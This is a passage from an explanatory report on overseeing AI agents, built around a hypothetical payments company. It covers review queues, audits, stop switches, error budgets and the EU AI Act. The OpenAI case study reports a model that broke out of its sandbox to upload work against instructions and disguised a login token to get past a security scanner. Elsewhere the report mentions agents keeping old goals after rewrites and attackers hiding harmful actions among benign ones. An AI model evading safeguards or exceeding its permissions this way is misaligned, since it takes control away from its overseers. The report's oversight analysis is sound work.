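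When a reviewer could handle 25 cases before tiring, sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best threshold sent 64% of actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Turan assumed how quickly reviewers tire and did not measure it in real people, so the result shows how more review could make a firm less safe.

The simulation also showed that an attacker could hide a harmful action among many harmless ones that also need approval. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time when the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and never when it sent 26%. A thief could try this on the payments company by opening hundreds of odd but honest-looking disputes before the fraudulent one.

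Some experimental evidence supports selective review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which sending only selected cases to people improved detection by about 15% over reviewing everything, at the same false alarm rate.

Choosing which cases people should review is difficult. Xu and colleagues tried sending people the questions on which the AI was least confident, but the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The payments company should therefore also select cases by facts that don't depend on the agent's confidence, such as the amount, whether the bank can reverse the payment, and whether the payee is new.

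Escalation tiers extend this idea by matching the amount of review to the possible harm. Refunds below $50 could go through with only occasional checks, larger ones could need one reviewer, and a change to a merchant's bank details could need two. With 418 alerts a day, the ten reviewers could spend half an hour on each of the 40 most serious and more than nine minutes on each of the others.

The responses can have tiers too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that let people edit an action before approving it, or that allow some actions, warn about others and require extra authorisation for the riskiest. These designs already exist, but there is still little evidence that tiers catch more errors.

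People seem to engage more with plans than with single steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. Many of the plan rejections presumably concern preferences rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision centred on a plan, but people's ability to stop such actions once they appeared did not improve to the same extent. At the payments company, a manager could approve the disputes team's method for handling a new type of claim, but somebody would still have to check that the agents followed it.

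*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a new interface for reviewing agents' work helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. A firm that judged the interface by its reviewers' speed and confidence would have overrated it.

Reviewers can also write down their own decision before they see the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this partly because of a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 people. Participants accepted fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when the design made them think before relying on it than when it simply showed them the AI's explanations. They liked the designs that made them think less than the others, and those designs take time, so the company should save them for its most serious cases.

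### Keeping reviewers alert and skilled

Planted errors show whether reviewers are still paying attention. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Suppose each reviewer at the payments company gets one planted error a day among the real alerts, and normally catches 90% of them. If the whole team's catch rate fell to 70%, the team would be expected to miss 15 planted errors a week instead of 5, and a manager would notice that at once.

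Judging one person takes longer, because a reviewer with a normal catch rate would still miss two or more of a week's five test cases about 8% of the time by chance. Over four weeks, a reviewer whose catch rate had fallen to 70% would miss about six of 20, while a normal reviewer would miss that many only about 1% of the time. The tests use less than 2% of the team's capacity, but they work only if reviewers can't tell them from real cases. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes. They suggest responding to missed cases with a break, different work or retraining.

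Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and having a second person look at any long run of approvals, but they didn't test either. The fall in detection during Anthropic's coding sessions supports keeping review sessions short. Rest may matter more than variety, since a 2015 laboratory study by Helton and Russell found that a complete break restored attention better than switching to another task.

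Rotation has a drawback that Yu and colleagues' data can't show. A reviewer who moves to new agents every week never learns what is normal for any of them, and so may miss a gradual change. The company could rotate people between reviewing and other work in the same team, which would give them relief and still use what they know.

Regular practice without AI is a natural response to the colonoscopy results, although that study didn't test whether practice restores lost skill. The payments company could have each reviewer settle two disputes a day from the original documents, without seeing the agent's decision. At half an hour each, this would take an eighth of the reviewer's day.

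It would also give the company 100 independent human decisions a week to compare with its agents' decisions. If the agents refund many doubtful claims that the reviewers refuse, the company has evidence of drift that checking refunds against the $50 limit could not provide. This comparison may justify the expense even if the effect on skill is small.

### Whether people add only someone to blame

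A sceptic could reasonably conclude that human review does little more than give a firm someone to blame. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only 6 of them. Adding a person to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Xu and colleagues found something similar with 1,586 questions on subjects including science, long documents and deception. They tested their methods on 952 of these. The AI was right on 68.9% of them, and a majority of the human participants was right on 49.9%. Combining the two raised accuracy to just 69.3%.

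*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) argues that because people and AI make different mistakes, a firm can do better than either alone by sending people the cases the AI handles badly and giving them suitable help. Xu and colleagues' results partly support this. The people were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have reached about 78% accuracy. However, the researchers had no reliable way to tell when to choose the person's answer.

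The participants were also paid members of the public who answered questions from the same material as the AI. A reviewer at the payments company, by contrast, can telephone the merchant, ask a colleague about last month's fraud, or notice that a rule is producing unfair results. The company then has information that the agent and its monitor never had. With newer models, there will probably be fewer cases in which people judge the same evidence better than the AI does, but a reviewer can still learn new facts by phoning someone.

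The objection therefore holds for people who approve a long stream of routine steps, but it is much weaker for people who review a few serious cases with enough time and access to their own evidence. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though its automated check did far better than the testers.

If a reviewer has only 14 seconds for each decision, the manager who set that workload should be held responsible for the result, not the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage careful review and keeping the job separate from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. Paying reviewers by the number of alerts they close also encourages them to approve too much.

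### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law makes human oversight compulsory for some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply an AI system, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this work must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
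- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the systems and suspend their use if certain serious risks arise.

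Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that these rules suit agents badly because they rely on a person being able to follow the system's actions in real time and reverse them. That may be impossible when agents work very fast or transfer money that can't be recovered. They also find a gap between the two articles, because providers must specify oversight measures but the Act doesn't clearly require deployers to implement all of them.

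Neither article limits how many cases one person may oversee. A Social Science Research Council primer, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, identifies four parts of effective oversight: knowledge of the system, observation, control and timely intervention. Article 14 addresses the first three fairly directly. But a firm could train its reviewers well, give them a stop button, and still send them more alerts than they can read in time to intervene.

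The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Council of the EU gave final approval to a delay on June 29, 2026 (CADE, *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*, 2026). The rules for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, will now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026 (datenrecht.ch, *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet*, 2026). The rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law will apply from August 2, 2028.

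Most of the payments company's agents would fall outside these duties even then. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists customer service agents that process refunds as high-risk only if they are part of credit or insurance decisions. The Act also exempts systems that detect financial fraud from its credit-scoring category. If the company later used its agents to judge whether shoppers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, Article 14 would probably apply to that system.

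## Records and independent audit

The staff who run the payments company's monitor also set its alert threshold, plant the errors that test it, and tell the directors how well it works. They may do all this honestly, but the directors can't check. Internal auditors can, because they have no part in running the agents, the monitor or the review queue. They test the company's oversight against original evidence and report to the board, not to the managers whose work they examine.

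Suppose the head of risk tells the board that the monitor catches 90% of wrong actions. An auditor finds that the figure comes from a test in which the monitoring team planted the errors itself. The auditor plants different ones, and also compares the list of agents the monitor covers with the list of logins in the payment software. If the monitor catches only 70% of the new errors and doesn't cover twelve agents that a supplier runs, the board learns of two problems it could not have found in the monitor's own reports.

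### The three lines

Most listed companies divide these responsibilities according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model, which Schuett (2023) describes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The first line delivers the firm's products and manages the risks of doing so. The second line, usually risk and compliance staff, gives the first line expert help but also monitors and challenges it. The third line, internal audit, stays out of operations and tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

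At the payments company, the managers of the disputes, payouts and fraud teams are the first line, and most of the agents work for them. The staff who run the monitor are the second line. The ten reviewers belong to the first line if they work for the disputes manager and to the second if they work for the head of risk.

The board needs the third line, internal audit, because outside directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. Schuett says the chief risk officer reports how much risk the company is taking, and the head of audit reports how far the board can trust that report. Studies that Schuett cites associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But well-run firms tend to have both good controls and good auditors, so we can't tell from these associations how much the auditors contribute.

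### Internal audit at AI developers

Schuett proposed that companies building the most capable AI models set up internal audit functions. Researchers at these companies often test models they helped to build, and have reasons to play down worrying results. The companies also promise in their safety policies to pause development if safeguards are inadequate, but a pause would be so expensive that the people involved have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Internal auditors could sit in on discussions of test results and safeguards, challenge biased interpretations, and check whether the company keeps its promises. They could also receive reports from employees who fear retaliation from their managers.

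Schuett cites OpenAI's board as an example of a badly informed board. It dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, and directors reportedly felt that he had withheld information from them. Schuett does not claim that an audit function would have changed the outcome, since many details are not public.

The proposal has drawbacks. Audits take up researchers' time and can delay a release by weeks or months. Few people know both auditing and AI. Senior managers also find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent, so Schuett wants outside auditors as well.

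When Schuett revised the article in 2024, none of the leading developers seemed to have an internal audit function, judging by public information. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, moves partway towards the proposal. Its eighth commitment requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories can decide who does the assessment.

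*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that most outside checks still covered particular models or security certifications, with little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance or their compliance with their own safety policies. In 2026 outsiders reviewed OpenAI's monitoring and the Hugging Face attack, but each review was a one-off project. A permanent audit team would choose its own subjects, with the board's approval.

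Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. This would also suit a firm the size of the payments company, which could not keep a full audit team busy. A firm can change the arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo, for example, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and did most of it in-house by 2024.

### What auditors need to see

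An auditor who read only the payments company's refund policy and the agents' instructions would conclude that the agents check merchants' evidence. To learn whether they do, the auditor needs case files, access logs and conversations with staff. Gomez and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits of actual work found that people systematically failed to follow existing procedures. If a company withholds this kind of evidence for security reasons, its auditors should say that they can give only limited assurance.

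Even full access to the logs may not be enough to settle a yes-or-no question about what an agent did. Many such questions are about whether an event in a certain legal category stood in a certain relation to another event. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record can settle a question of this kind only if it contains both the category and the relation. The relation might be that one piece of information came from another, or that a permission was valid when it was used.

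Janssen applies this criterion to four questions, using a basic log that records only what action occurred, when, and whether the software permitted it. The table adapts these questions to agents in a firm.

| Question | What the basic log shows | What the record must add |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the firm? | An agent sent a message | What kind of data it contained, and whether the recipient was outside the firm |
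| Could a person have intervened? | The agent acted | Who had authority to stop it, and how long they had |
| Did the barrier around confidential information hold? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Which side of the barrier each was on, and whether the message drew on the file |
| Was the agent's permission valid? | The agent used it | Who granted it, for what, and when it ended |

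Asking the last question would have revealed that the dispute agents still had access to bank details. The software still permitted that access, so a log that only marked each use as permitted would have shown no problem. Recording the permission's purpose and end date would have shown that it should have ended on Sunday.

### The deal papers and the trading desk

In Janssen's main example, one agent in an organization is allowed to read confidential papers about a business deal, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. Both permissions are legitimate, but there would be a breach if information from the papers reached the traders, who could then profit from it illegally.

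Suppose the first agent opens a paper about a planned takeover at 10:02 and writes in a shared notes file at 10:05. The second agent reads the notes at 10:15, and at 10:20 it tells the trading desk that the target company's shares look cheap. The note may have mentioned the takeover, or it may have been about a meeting, and the second agent got its idea from a newspaper article it had read that morning. The basic log would be identical in both cases, so no analysis of it can tell them apart.

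To answer the question, an auditor needs a record that labels the papers as confidential and the trading desk as barred from seeing them. The record also has to link the message to the note and the note to the paper. Otherwise the auditor would see a confidential paper and a message to a barred desk, with nothing to connect them. If the record had only the links, the auditor could trace the message back to the paper but would not know that the paper was confidential.

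Labels are fairly easy to add, but links are harder. One method, which security engineers call taint tracking, marks everything an agent writes after it has read a confidential paper, and everything another agent writes after reading the marked text. If no marked text reaches the desk, the firm has good evidence that the barrier held. But taint tracking would also mark the note about the meeting, so a marked message shows only that a breach was possible.

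Janssen also lists channels the record can miss. A person can read something on one screen and type it into another. A summary can omit where its contents came from, which matters for agents that work from summaries of their own earlier activity. The record also can't show what happened inside the model, so it can establish that an agent had read a note but not that the note influenced its message.

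The argument is nearly a tautology, since a record can't provide information it doesn't contain. Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if firms' records already met it, and planned an experiment to test its practical value. Three panels of specialists would answer the same questions about the same cases. One panel would see only the basic log, the second would see the log and the links, and the third would see the log, links and labels. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be false or trivial for such cases. The July 2026 version of the paper contains no results because Janssen had not yet recruited participants.

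The experiment may overstate the benefit of richer records, because real auditors can look beyond the log. An auditor who found one suspicious message could open the notes file and read the note, provided the firm had kept it. Labels and links become worth adding when there are thousands of messages a day, too many for anyone to open every note.

At the payments company, an auditor needs to determine whether an agent consulted the merchant's evidence before approving a doubtful claim. The record has to show that the claim was doubtful, that the file contained the evidence for that dispute, and that the agent opened the file before approving the claim. If the log showed only that the agent opened some evidence file, an agent that opened the file for the wrong dispute would pass the audit.

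The agents should not decide which claims are labeled doubtful. They could start labeling most claims routine, and an auditor who checked only the doubtful ones would miss the change. More generally, Janssen points out that a record can meet the criterion and still be incomplete or false. Software can make any later change to a log detectable, but this doesn't make the original entries true.

The criterion does not cover drift, because drift is a pattern across many actions and Janssen considers only findings about particular events. But auditors can measure drift by answering the same question for many claims and tracking the share of claims that get each answer.

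European law has not settled what agents' records must contain. The AI Act's Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but Janssen notes that its wording does not demand labels or links. A firm could therefore comply with Article 12 and still have no evidence that its staff could oversee the system effectively, as Article 14 requires. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues described the technical standards for logging as still in draft. They concluded that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements, partly because providers must distinguish expected adaptation from substantial modification.

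### How many cases an auditor has to open

Auditors usually test a sample. If a share p of all actions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n actions includes at least one wrong action is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

One person can audit 60 actions in a day. At the payments company's error rate of 0.1%, a sample of that size has a 6% chance of including an error. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs to check about 2,995 actions, which takes 50 days. If the auditor recognises only half of the errors, the required sample roughly doubles.

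A sample of 60 actions with no errors is weak evidence that the error rate is low. Even if 4.9% of the agents' actions were wrong, nearly 1,000 a day, about one in twenty samples of that size would contain no errors.

Random sampling is an even worse way to check the monitor. Each day the monitor flags 418 actions and misses two errors among the 19,582 it doesn't flag. An auditor would have to sample about 29,000 unflagged actions for a 95% chance of including a missed error. It takes much less work to plant errors, or to check whether the monitor flagged errors that customers and the bank have reported.

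Sampling works well for common faults, such as the drifting agents' habit of approving doubtful claims without opening the evidence. Agents may skip a step hundreds of times for each large loss that results, so auditors should test whether agents follow the procedure as well as whether individual payments are right.

### Periodic and continuous audit

High-risk areas usually get an audit once a year, and low-risk areas every two or three years, according to Gomez and colleagues. Agents can change much faster. Suppose the payments company has quarterly audits, and its agents' error rate doubles to 0.2% just after one. If the agents work every day, the drift adds 20 wrong actions a day, or about 1,800 in the 90 days before the next audit. With annual audits, it would add 7,300. Drift that began at a random time between audits would add about half as many on average.

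The next audit might not detect the change either. A sample of 2,995 actions would contain about three errors at the old rate and six at the new one, but the old rate would also produce six or more by chance about one time in twelve.

Janssen uses Ashby's law to argue that a periodic audit can't be the only oversight of a fleet of agents, because it acts once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. The payments company's quarterly sample would supply about 34 of the roughly 20,500 bits needed to know which of the quarter's actions were wrong. Janssen presents the argument as an application of the law, not a proof, but it seems right when audit is the only check. An audit can do more good when there are other checks to improve, because if it leads the company to correct a badly set monitor, for example, every later payment is affected.

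More frequent full audits are hard to sustain because the staff being audited have to find documents, give interviews and fix problems while doing their normal work. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas and for follow-up after serious incidents. Auditors can also do a rapid review of an unexpected problem, but that still takes six to eight weeks. If nobody stopped the agents in the meantime, the drift would add 840 to 1,120 wrong actions.

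In a continuous audit, software runs the auditors' tests all the time. For example, a program could compare each night's refunds with the access log and count the doubtful claims that agents had approved without opening the evidence. The auditors would see a rise within days, without asking the disputes team for anything. But the company has to build and maintain the software, find auditors who understand it, and protect another large store of customers' data.

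The auditors may also lose their independence gradually. Suppose the disputes manager starts to rely on the nightly figure, and the company then asks the auditors to choose the level at which the program should hold refunds. The auditors would then be operating a control, and next year they would have to judge their own work. Gomez and colleagues raise a similar concern about auditors who join from technical teams and examine controls they recently helped to design, and they recommend a cooling-off period. For the nightly test, a better remedy is to give it to the risk team once managers depend on it, and have the auditors examine it like any other control.

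Gomez and colleagues also mention that automated audit tools need oversight themselves, which could lead to an infinite regress. In practice, a person can end the regress by opening a few dozen cases and comparing them with the tool's results. This would also reveal whether agents are ignoring what the files contain. The nightly test can't detect this if the agents' instructions tell them to open every file, because they will pass just by doing so.

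The payments company should therefore automate checks of facts that change quickly and can be verified from a log, such as which permissions are still active and which agents the monitor covers. An annual audit is enough for matters that change more slowly, such as who may change the refund policy and whether the board receives accurate reports. Gomez and colleagues recommend much the same division for AI developers.

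### What surveys of internal auditors show

*Internal Audit Function* (Morrison, 2026) reports that most internal audit teams answer directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. The Three Lines Model calls for this reporting line. The finding comes from a late-2025 survey of 373 heads of internal audit, 84% of them in the United States, by the Internal Audit Foundation, which is linked to the IIA.

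Many of these teams are short of people and money. Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card* reports that 18% of respondents to the same survey said their staff had shrunk in 2025, up from 11% the year before and close to the 19% recorded in 2009 during the financial crisis. The IIA's *Internal Audit Is Being Asked to Do More with Less* reports that 59% of teams closely aligned with their organization's strategy had sufficient funding, compared with 29% of those only somewhat aligned. The IIA's president sees this as a reason for auditors to align more closely. It could also mean that auditors get more money when their priorities suit senior management, which is a mild form of the influence Schuett warned about.

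More audit teams now plan to assess AI than feel able to do it well. *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit* (Loupe, November 2026) reported that 77% of teams had AI assessments in their audit plans. Optro's *Focus on the Future 2026* found that only 28% of audit leaders were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively, and that 63% of organizations had not formally defined how much AI risk they would accept or how they would govern AI. Both of Optro's figures come from a survey of 213 audit leaders around the world, described in AuditBoard's *Internal Audit Profession Must Embrace AI* (2025). Confidence may have risen in the year between Optro's report and Loupe's.

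Similarly, in another survey, which the IIA (2026) reported in February, only four in ten of more than 370 senior audit leaders in North America thought their teams were adequately prepared for fraud that uses AI. The Internal Audit Foundation ran the survey with AuditBoard, which sells audit software and so has an interest in auditors feeling unprepared.

Auditors' own use of AI is a poor guide to how well they can audit it. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, polled 743 audit professionals at a webinar, and 93% of audit leaders reported some use of AI. The main uses were separate tasks such as planning and drafting, and only 30% used it to test evidence. People who attend such a webinar are probably more interested in AI than most auditors.

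All these figures concern AI in general, so a team that has assessed one chatbot may count the same as a team that has tested 200 agents with access to payments. More worryingly, *AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026) reports that most organizations have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works, and that internal auditors often find errors only after AI output has reached the board, a regulator or the public.

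### Audit and Beer's System 3*

Beer gave audit as an example of System 3*, and both bypass the reports that operations produce about themselves. But System 3* serves the managers who run the firm day to day. A manager who checks 50 claims on Thursday can change the agents' instructions on Friday. Internal auditors report to the board because the managers' decisions may be the problem. If the disputes agents skip evidence because a manager set a target for closing cases quickly, that manager may not be the best person to receive the finding. The board can remove the target, though it may not meet for several weeks.

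An audit also follows a plan, usually for the next 12 months, and tests evidence against a standard the auditors chose beforehand. This makes it harder for managers to steer auditors away from an awkward subject, and lets the board compare one year with the next. But the plan covers risks that somebody has already identified, whereas System 3* is meant to catch the unexpected. A firm that relied on its annual audit for this purpose would get too few checks, mostly in places where it already expected trouble.

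The payments company therefore needs managers who open cases themselves, and auditors who check whether the managers do so and what they change as a result. The auditors can also leave a few days unplanned each quarter, and decide on the morning of each one which team's cases to open.

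## Stopping agents, repairing damage and taking work back

A firm is not in control of its agents if it can't correct the faults it notices. Suppose a badly worded change to the payments company's instructions raises the agents' errors from 20 a day to 120. With a monitor that catches 90% of errors, the reviewers would confirm about 108 on the first day instead of the usual 18, so they would know by evening that something was wrong. But if the only engineer who can change the instructions is away until the following week, the agents will keep making these errors until then, and the reviewers can do little except record them.

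Chin and colleagues point out that an intervention can also fail because it comes at the wrong time or place. For example, pausing the disputes agents prevents new refunds but doesn't stop the ones already waiting to go to the bank.

### What a delay costs

The agents work around the clock, so 120 wrong actions a day is five an hour. The damage before a stop is

wrong actions per day × days until the stop

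The agents take 10 wrong actions if they are stopped within two hours and 600 if they are stopped after five days. They would have made 100 errors in those five days even without the fault, so the fault caused the other 500.

The delay includes the time it takes to notice the fault, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Suppose the monitor takes half an hour to raise the alarm, and deciding and acting take the rest of the five days. An instant monitor would prevent two or three of the 600 errors, while a person on call with a working stop button could prevent nearly all of them.

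Pausing the whole fleet also costs money, because it delays about 833 actions an hour, nearly all of which are fine. If an hour's pause costs $300 in late payments and complaints, and letting the fault run for an hour costs $1,500, pausing while staff investigate is cheaper whenever the chance of a real fault is above one in five. A sixfold rise in confirmed errors easily meets that threshold, but a single alert doesn't if only 4% of alerts are real.

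### From new instructions to human staff

The table lists the company's possible responses, from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Response | What it needs in advance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revise instructions | Saved versions, and a test of the agents' behaviour | Agents may carry on as before |
| Withdraw a tool | Separate credentials for each agent | Jobs can stop halfway |
| Narrow autonomy | Limits that staff can change quickly | More cases wait for people |
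| Reverse actions | A record of each change and a way to undo it | Some effects are permanent |
| Stop the fleet | A switch the agents can't reach, and practice using it | Sound work stops too |
| Return work to people | Trained staff with access to the systems | It is slow and expensive |

New instructions work only if the agents follow them, and in Menon and colleagues' experiment some models kept pursuing their old goal after a rewrite. Going back to instructions that worked is safer. Telukunta and colleagues recommend reverting code, prompts and policies together, since nobody may have tested an old prompt with newer tools. They also recommend trying changes on a small group first. If the faulty instructions had gone to only ten of the 200 agents, they would have caused about five extra wrong actions a day instead of 100.

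Withdrawing a tool stops an agent from using it, whatever the agent believes about its instructions, but can leave problems the agent can no longer fix. For example, an agent that has frozen a merchant's account can't unfreeze it after losing access. The agent may also keep trying to use the tool. Telukunta and colleagues warn of "retry storms", in which refusals and failed attempts build up in an agent's context and lead to more attempts. They advise clearing these from the context.

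A stop switch has to cover subagents, scheduled jobs and queued payments as well as the agents people can see. Telukunta and colleagues recommend separate switches for groups of agents and for the whole fleet, with quarterly drills in which staff record how long a stop takes. Without a drill, any estimate of that time is a guess. They also suggest deliberately shutting down some agents and feeding others false tool responses to test whether the safeguards work.

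### What nobody can undo

Reversing an action usually means taking a second action that offsets the first. If an agent charges a merchant twice, a refund corrects the balance, but it doesn't repair the harm if the merchant missed its payroll in the meantime. The company also can't recover money that a thief has withdrawn, or undo the disclosure of customer data that an agent emailed to a stranger.

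Telukunta and colleagues require that a firm's interventions can return an agent to safe operation from any state it can reach. A firm can meet this requirement and still be unable to repair the damage the agent did. They therefore want the software that agents act through to be built from the start with ways to offset those actions. If an action can't be offset, the firm can only limit it, delay it or require approval beforehand.

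Delaying an action gives the company time to cancel it. Suppose all the wrong actions are payments to new bank accounts, and the company holds such payments for 24 hours. If it stops the agents within two hours, it can cancel all ten wrong payments. If it takes five days, it can cancel the last 120, but the other 480 will already have gone out. The hold also makes every honest merchant with a new account wait a day, so it makes sense only where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

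Staff also have to find the actions that need reversing. The agents take 100,000 actions in five days, and reviewers who find 90% of the 600 errors will miss 60. If each record includes the version of the instructions in force, the company can at least list everyone affected by the faulty version and ask them to check their payments.

### Error budgets

Engineers who run large online services often set an allowance for failures, called an error budget, and make fewer risky changes as they use it up. Telukunta and colleagues apply this method to agents' decisions:

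error budget = (1 − target success rate) × number of actions

With a target of 99.9% and 600,000 actions a month, the payments company has a monthly budget of 600 errors. That budget lasts 30 days at 20 errors a day, but only five days at 120. The company can tie the agents' autonomy to how much of the budget is left, giving them more freedom while plenty remains, sending more decisions to human review as it runs down, and refusing to expand their autonomy further once it is gone.

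A company that waited for the budget to run out would respond after 600 errors, which is no better than the five-day stop. It should also watch how fast the agents use the budget. A normal day uses about 3% of it, and a day with the fault uses 20%. If the company narrowed the agents' autonomy as soon as one day's errors reached 60, it would act after about 12 hours, and normal day-to-day variation would almost never trigger the rule.

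Narrowing agents' autonomy gives more work to people who may already be busy. If the company sent just a tenth of its agents' actions for approval, its reviewers would receive 2,000 cases a day but could examine only 600. The company therefore has to narrow autonomy partly by having agents do less, which makes customers wait longer.

The directors should choose the target, because it determines how many customers the company is willing to wrong. The disputes manager would probably prefer a loose target and the head of risk a strict one, since each answers for different complaints. At 99.9%, the agents' ordinary errors would use the whole budget and would exceed it by chance in almost half of all months. A target of about 99.89% allows 650 errors and would avoid most of these false alarms, but it would be based on what the agents already achieve, not on what customers should have to accept.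 At 99.99%, the budget would be 60 errors and last three days, so the company would have to improve its agents or keep them under tight limits for most of the month.

A single budget also counts all errors equally, however serious they are. The company could keep a separate budget for serious errors. For some of these, such as sending a merchant's payouts to a thief, one case should be enough to narrow autonomy.

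Undetected errors are a worse problem because they don't count against the budget. Suppose the agents make 120 errors a day and the company detects 10% of them. In a 30-day month, the agents make 3,600 errors but the company counts only 360, which is well within its budget of 600, so it lets them keep their autonomy. If monitoring gets worse, the company counts even fewer errors, and the formula can then give the agents more autonomy.

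The company can partly correct for this by dividing the number of errors it finds by the catch rate it measures with planted errors. Here, 360 divided by 0.1 gives the true 3,600. The correction covers only the kinds of error that staff thought to plant. The doubtful $50 refunds would still count as successes unless somebody had defined skipping the evidence as an error. The company shouldn't leave that definition to the team whose agents would lose autonomy, and the auditors should check the count.

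### OpenAI's pause and restart

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) explains why the company withdrew a model from its own staff. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In limited internal use, it also kept going when it should have stopped.

In one test, OpenAI asked the model to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The public benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in the software that was supposed to keep it off the internet, and uploaded its work. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting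 entries cited it. The harm was small because the upload was a useful research result, but OpenAI could not take it back, and the same would have been true of a customer's bank details.

In another case, a scanner blocked one of the model's actions because its code contained a login token. Instead of stopping, the model worked around the block by splitting the token into two pieces, disguising them and reassembling them when the code ran.

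OpenAI then paused internal access and made four changes. It built new tests from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks and to take fewer unwanted actions without permission. It added a monitor that reads the whole course of a task and can pause the task for the user to inspect. It also made the model's past actions easier for users to see.

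Before restoring limited access, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The misses included a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to end on that machine if it had not timed out. An error budget should count near misses like this, because the next such command may not time out.

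This is reasonable evidence that the safeguards work against failures OpenAI had already seen, but weaker evidence that they work against new ones, because OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to similar incidents. OpenAI also notes that the model would not necessarily attempt the same misbehaviour in each rerun. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had observed no serious evasion of the safeguards.

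The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the details, but objected to the restart. He argued that OpenAI had mostly got better at catching the model's attempts to get around security and had not removed its tendency to make them. A company would dismiss an employee who kept making such attempts, so in his view it should permanently withdraw a model that does. OpenAI's extra training answers part of this objection, but Mowshowitz doubts that forgetting instructions was the main cause. The login token case supports his doubt, because the model wrote openly that it was evading the scanner.

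The objection matters even more for a firm that rents its models, because it usually can't retrain them. Before restarting an agent, the firm should decide whether the fault lies in the model or in something the firm controls, such as its instructions. If a model keeps trying to get around limits that other models stay within, switching to another model is the better fix.

### Klarna's partial return to people

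Klarna, a Swedish pay-later bank, is often cited as having replaced its customer service staff with AI and then had to bring people back. Klarna launched its AI assistant in early 2024 and said it could do the work of 700 full-time human agents. Outsource Accelerator reports that in May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely and wanted customers to always be able to reach a human.

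However, Klarna had never handed all its customer service over to its AI assistant. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, the company hoped the new recruits would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" it still paid other firms to provide. The assistant also kept taking on a larger share of the work. By the third quarter of 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, Customer Experience Dive reports.

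Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, signed in February 2026, describes a mix of AI and human support. The assistant handles support and complaints around the clock in more than 25 markets. Customers whose problems it can't resolve can ask for a person or a callback, and specialist teams take complex or serious complaints. In an interview that month, covered by Customer Experience Dive, Siemiatkowski called human contact a "VIP experience". He said AI answers the easy questions and Klarna recruits some of its human agents from among its customers. In November 2026 Klarna began offering a small group of users an assistant that also helps with returns and bookings, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*.

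Klarna therefore let customers reach people again while keeping the AI. The evidence about quality is thin, because it comes mainly from Siemiatkowski, who described satisfaction with the new human agents as "through the roof". But the case shows how slowly a firm may respond to a gradual decline. Klarna launched the assistant in early 2024 and publicly changed course more than a year later. No single bad answer would have triggered an alarm, and the savings were much easier to see than the lost quality.

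### Keeping people who can take over

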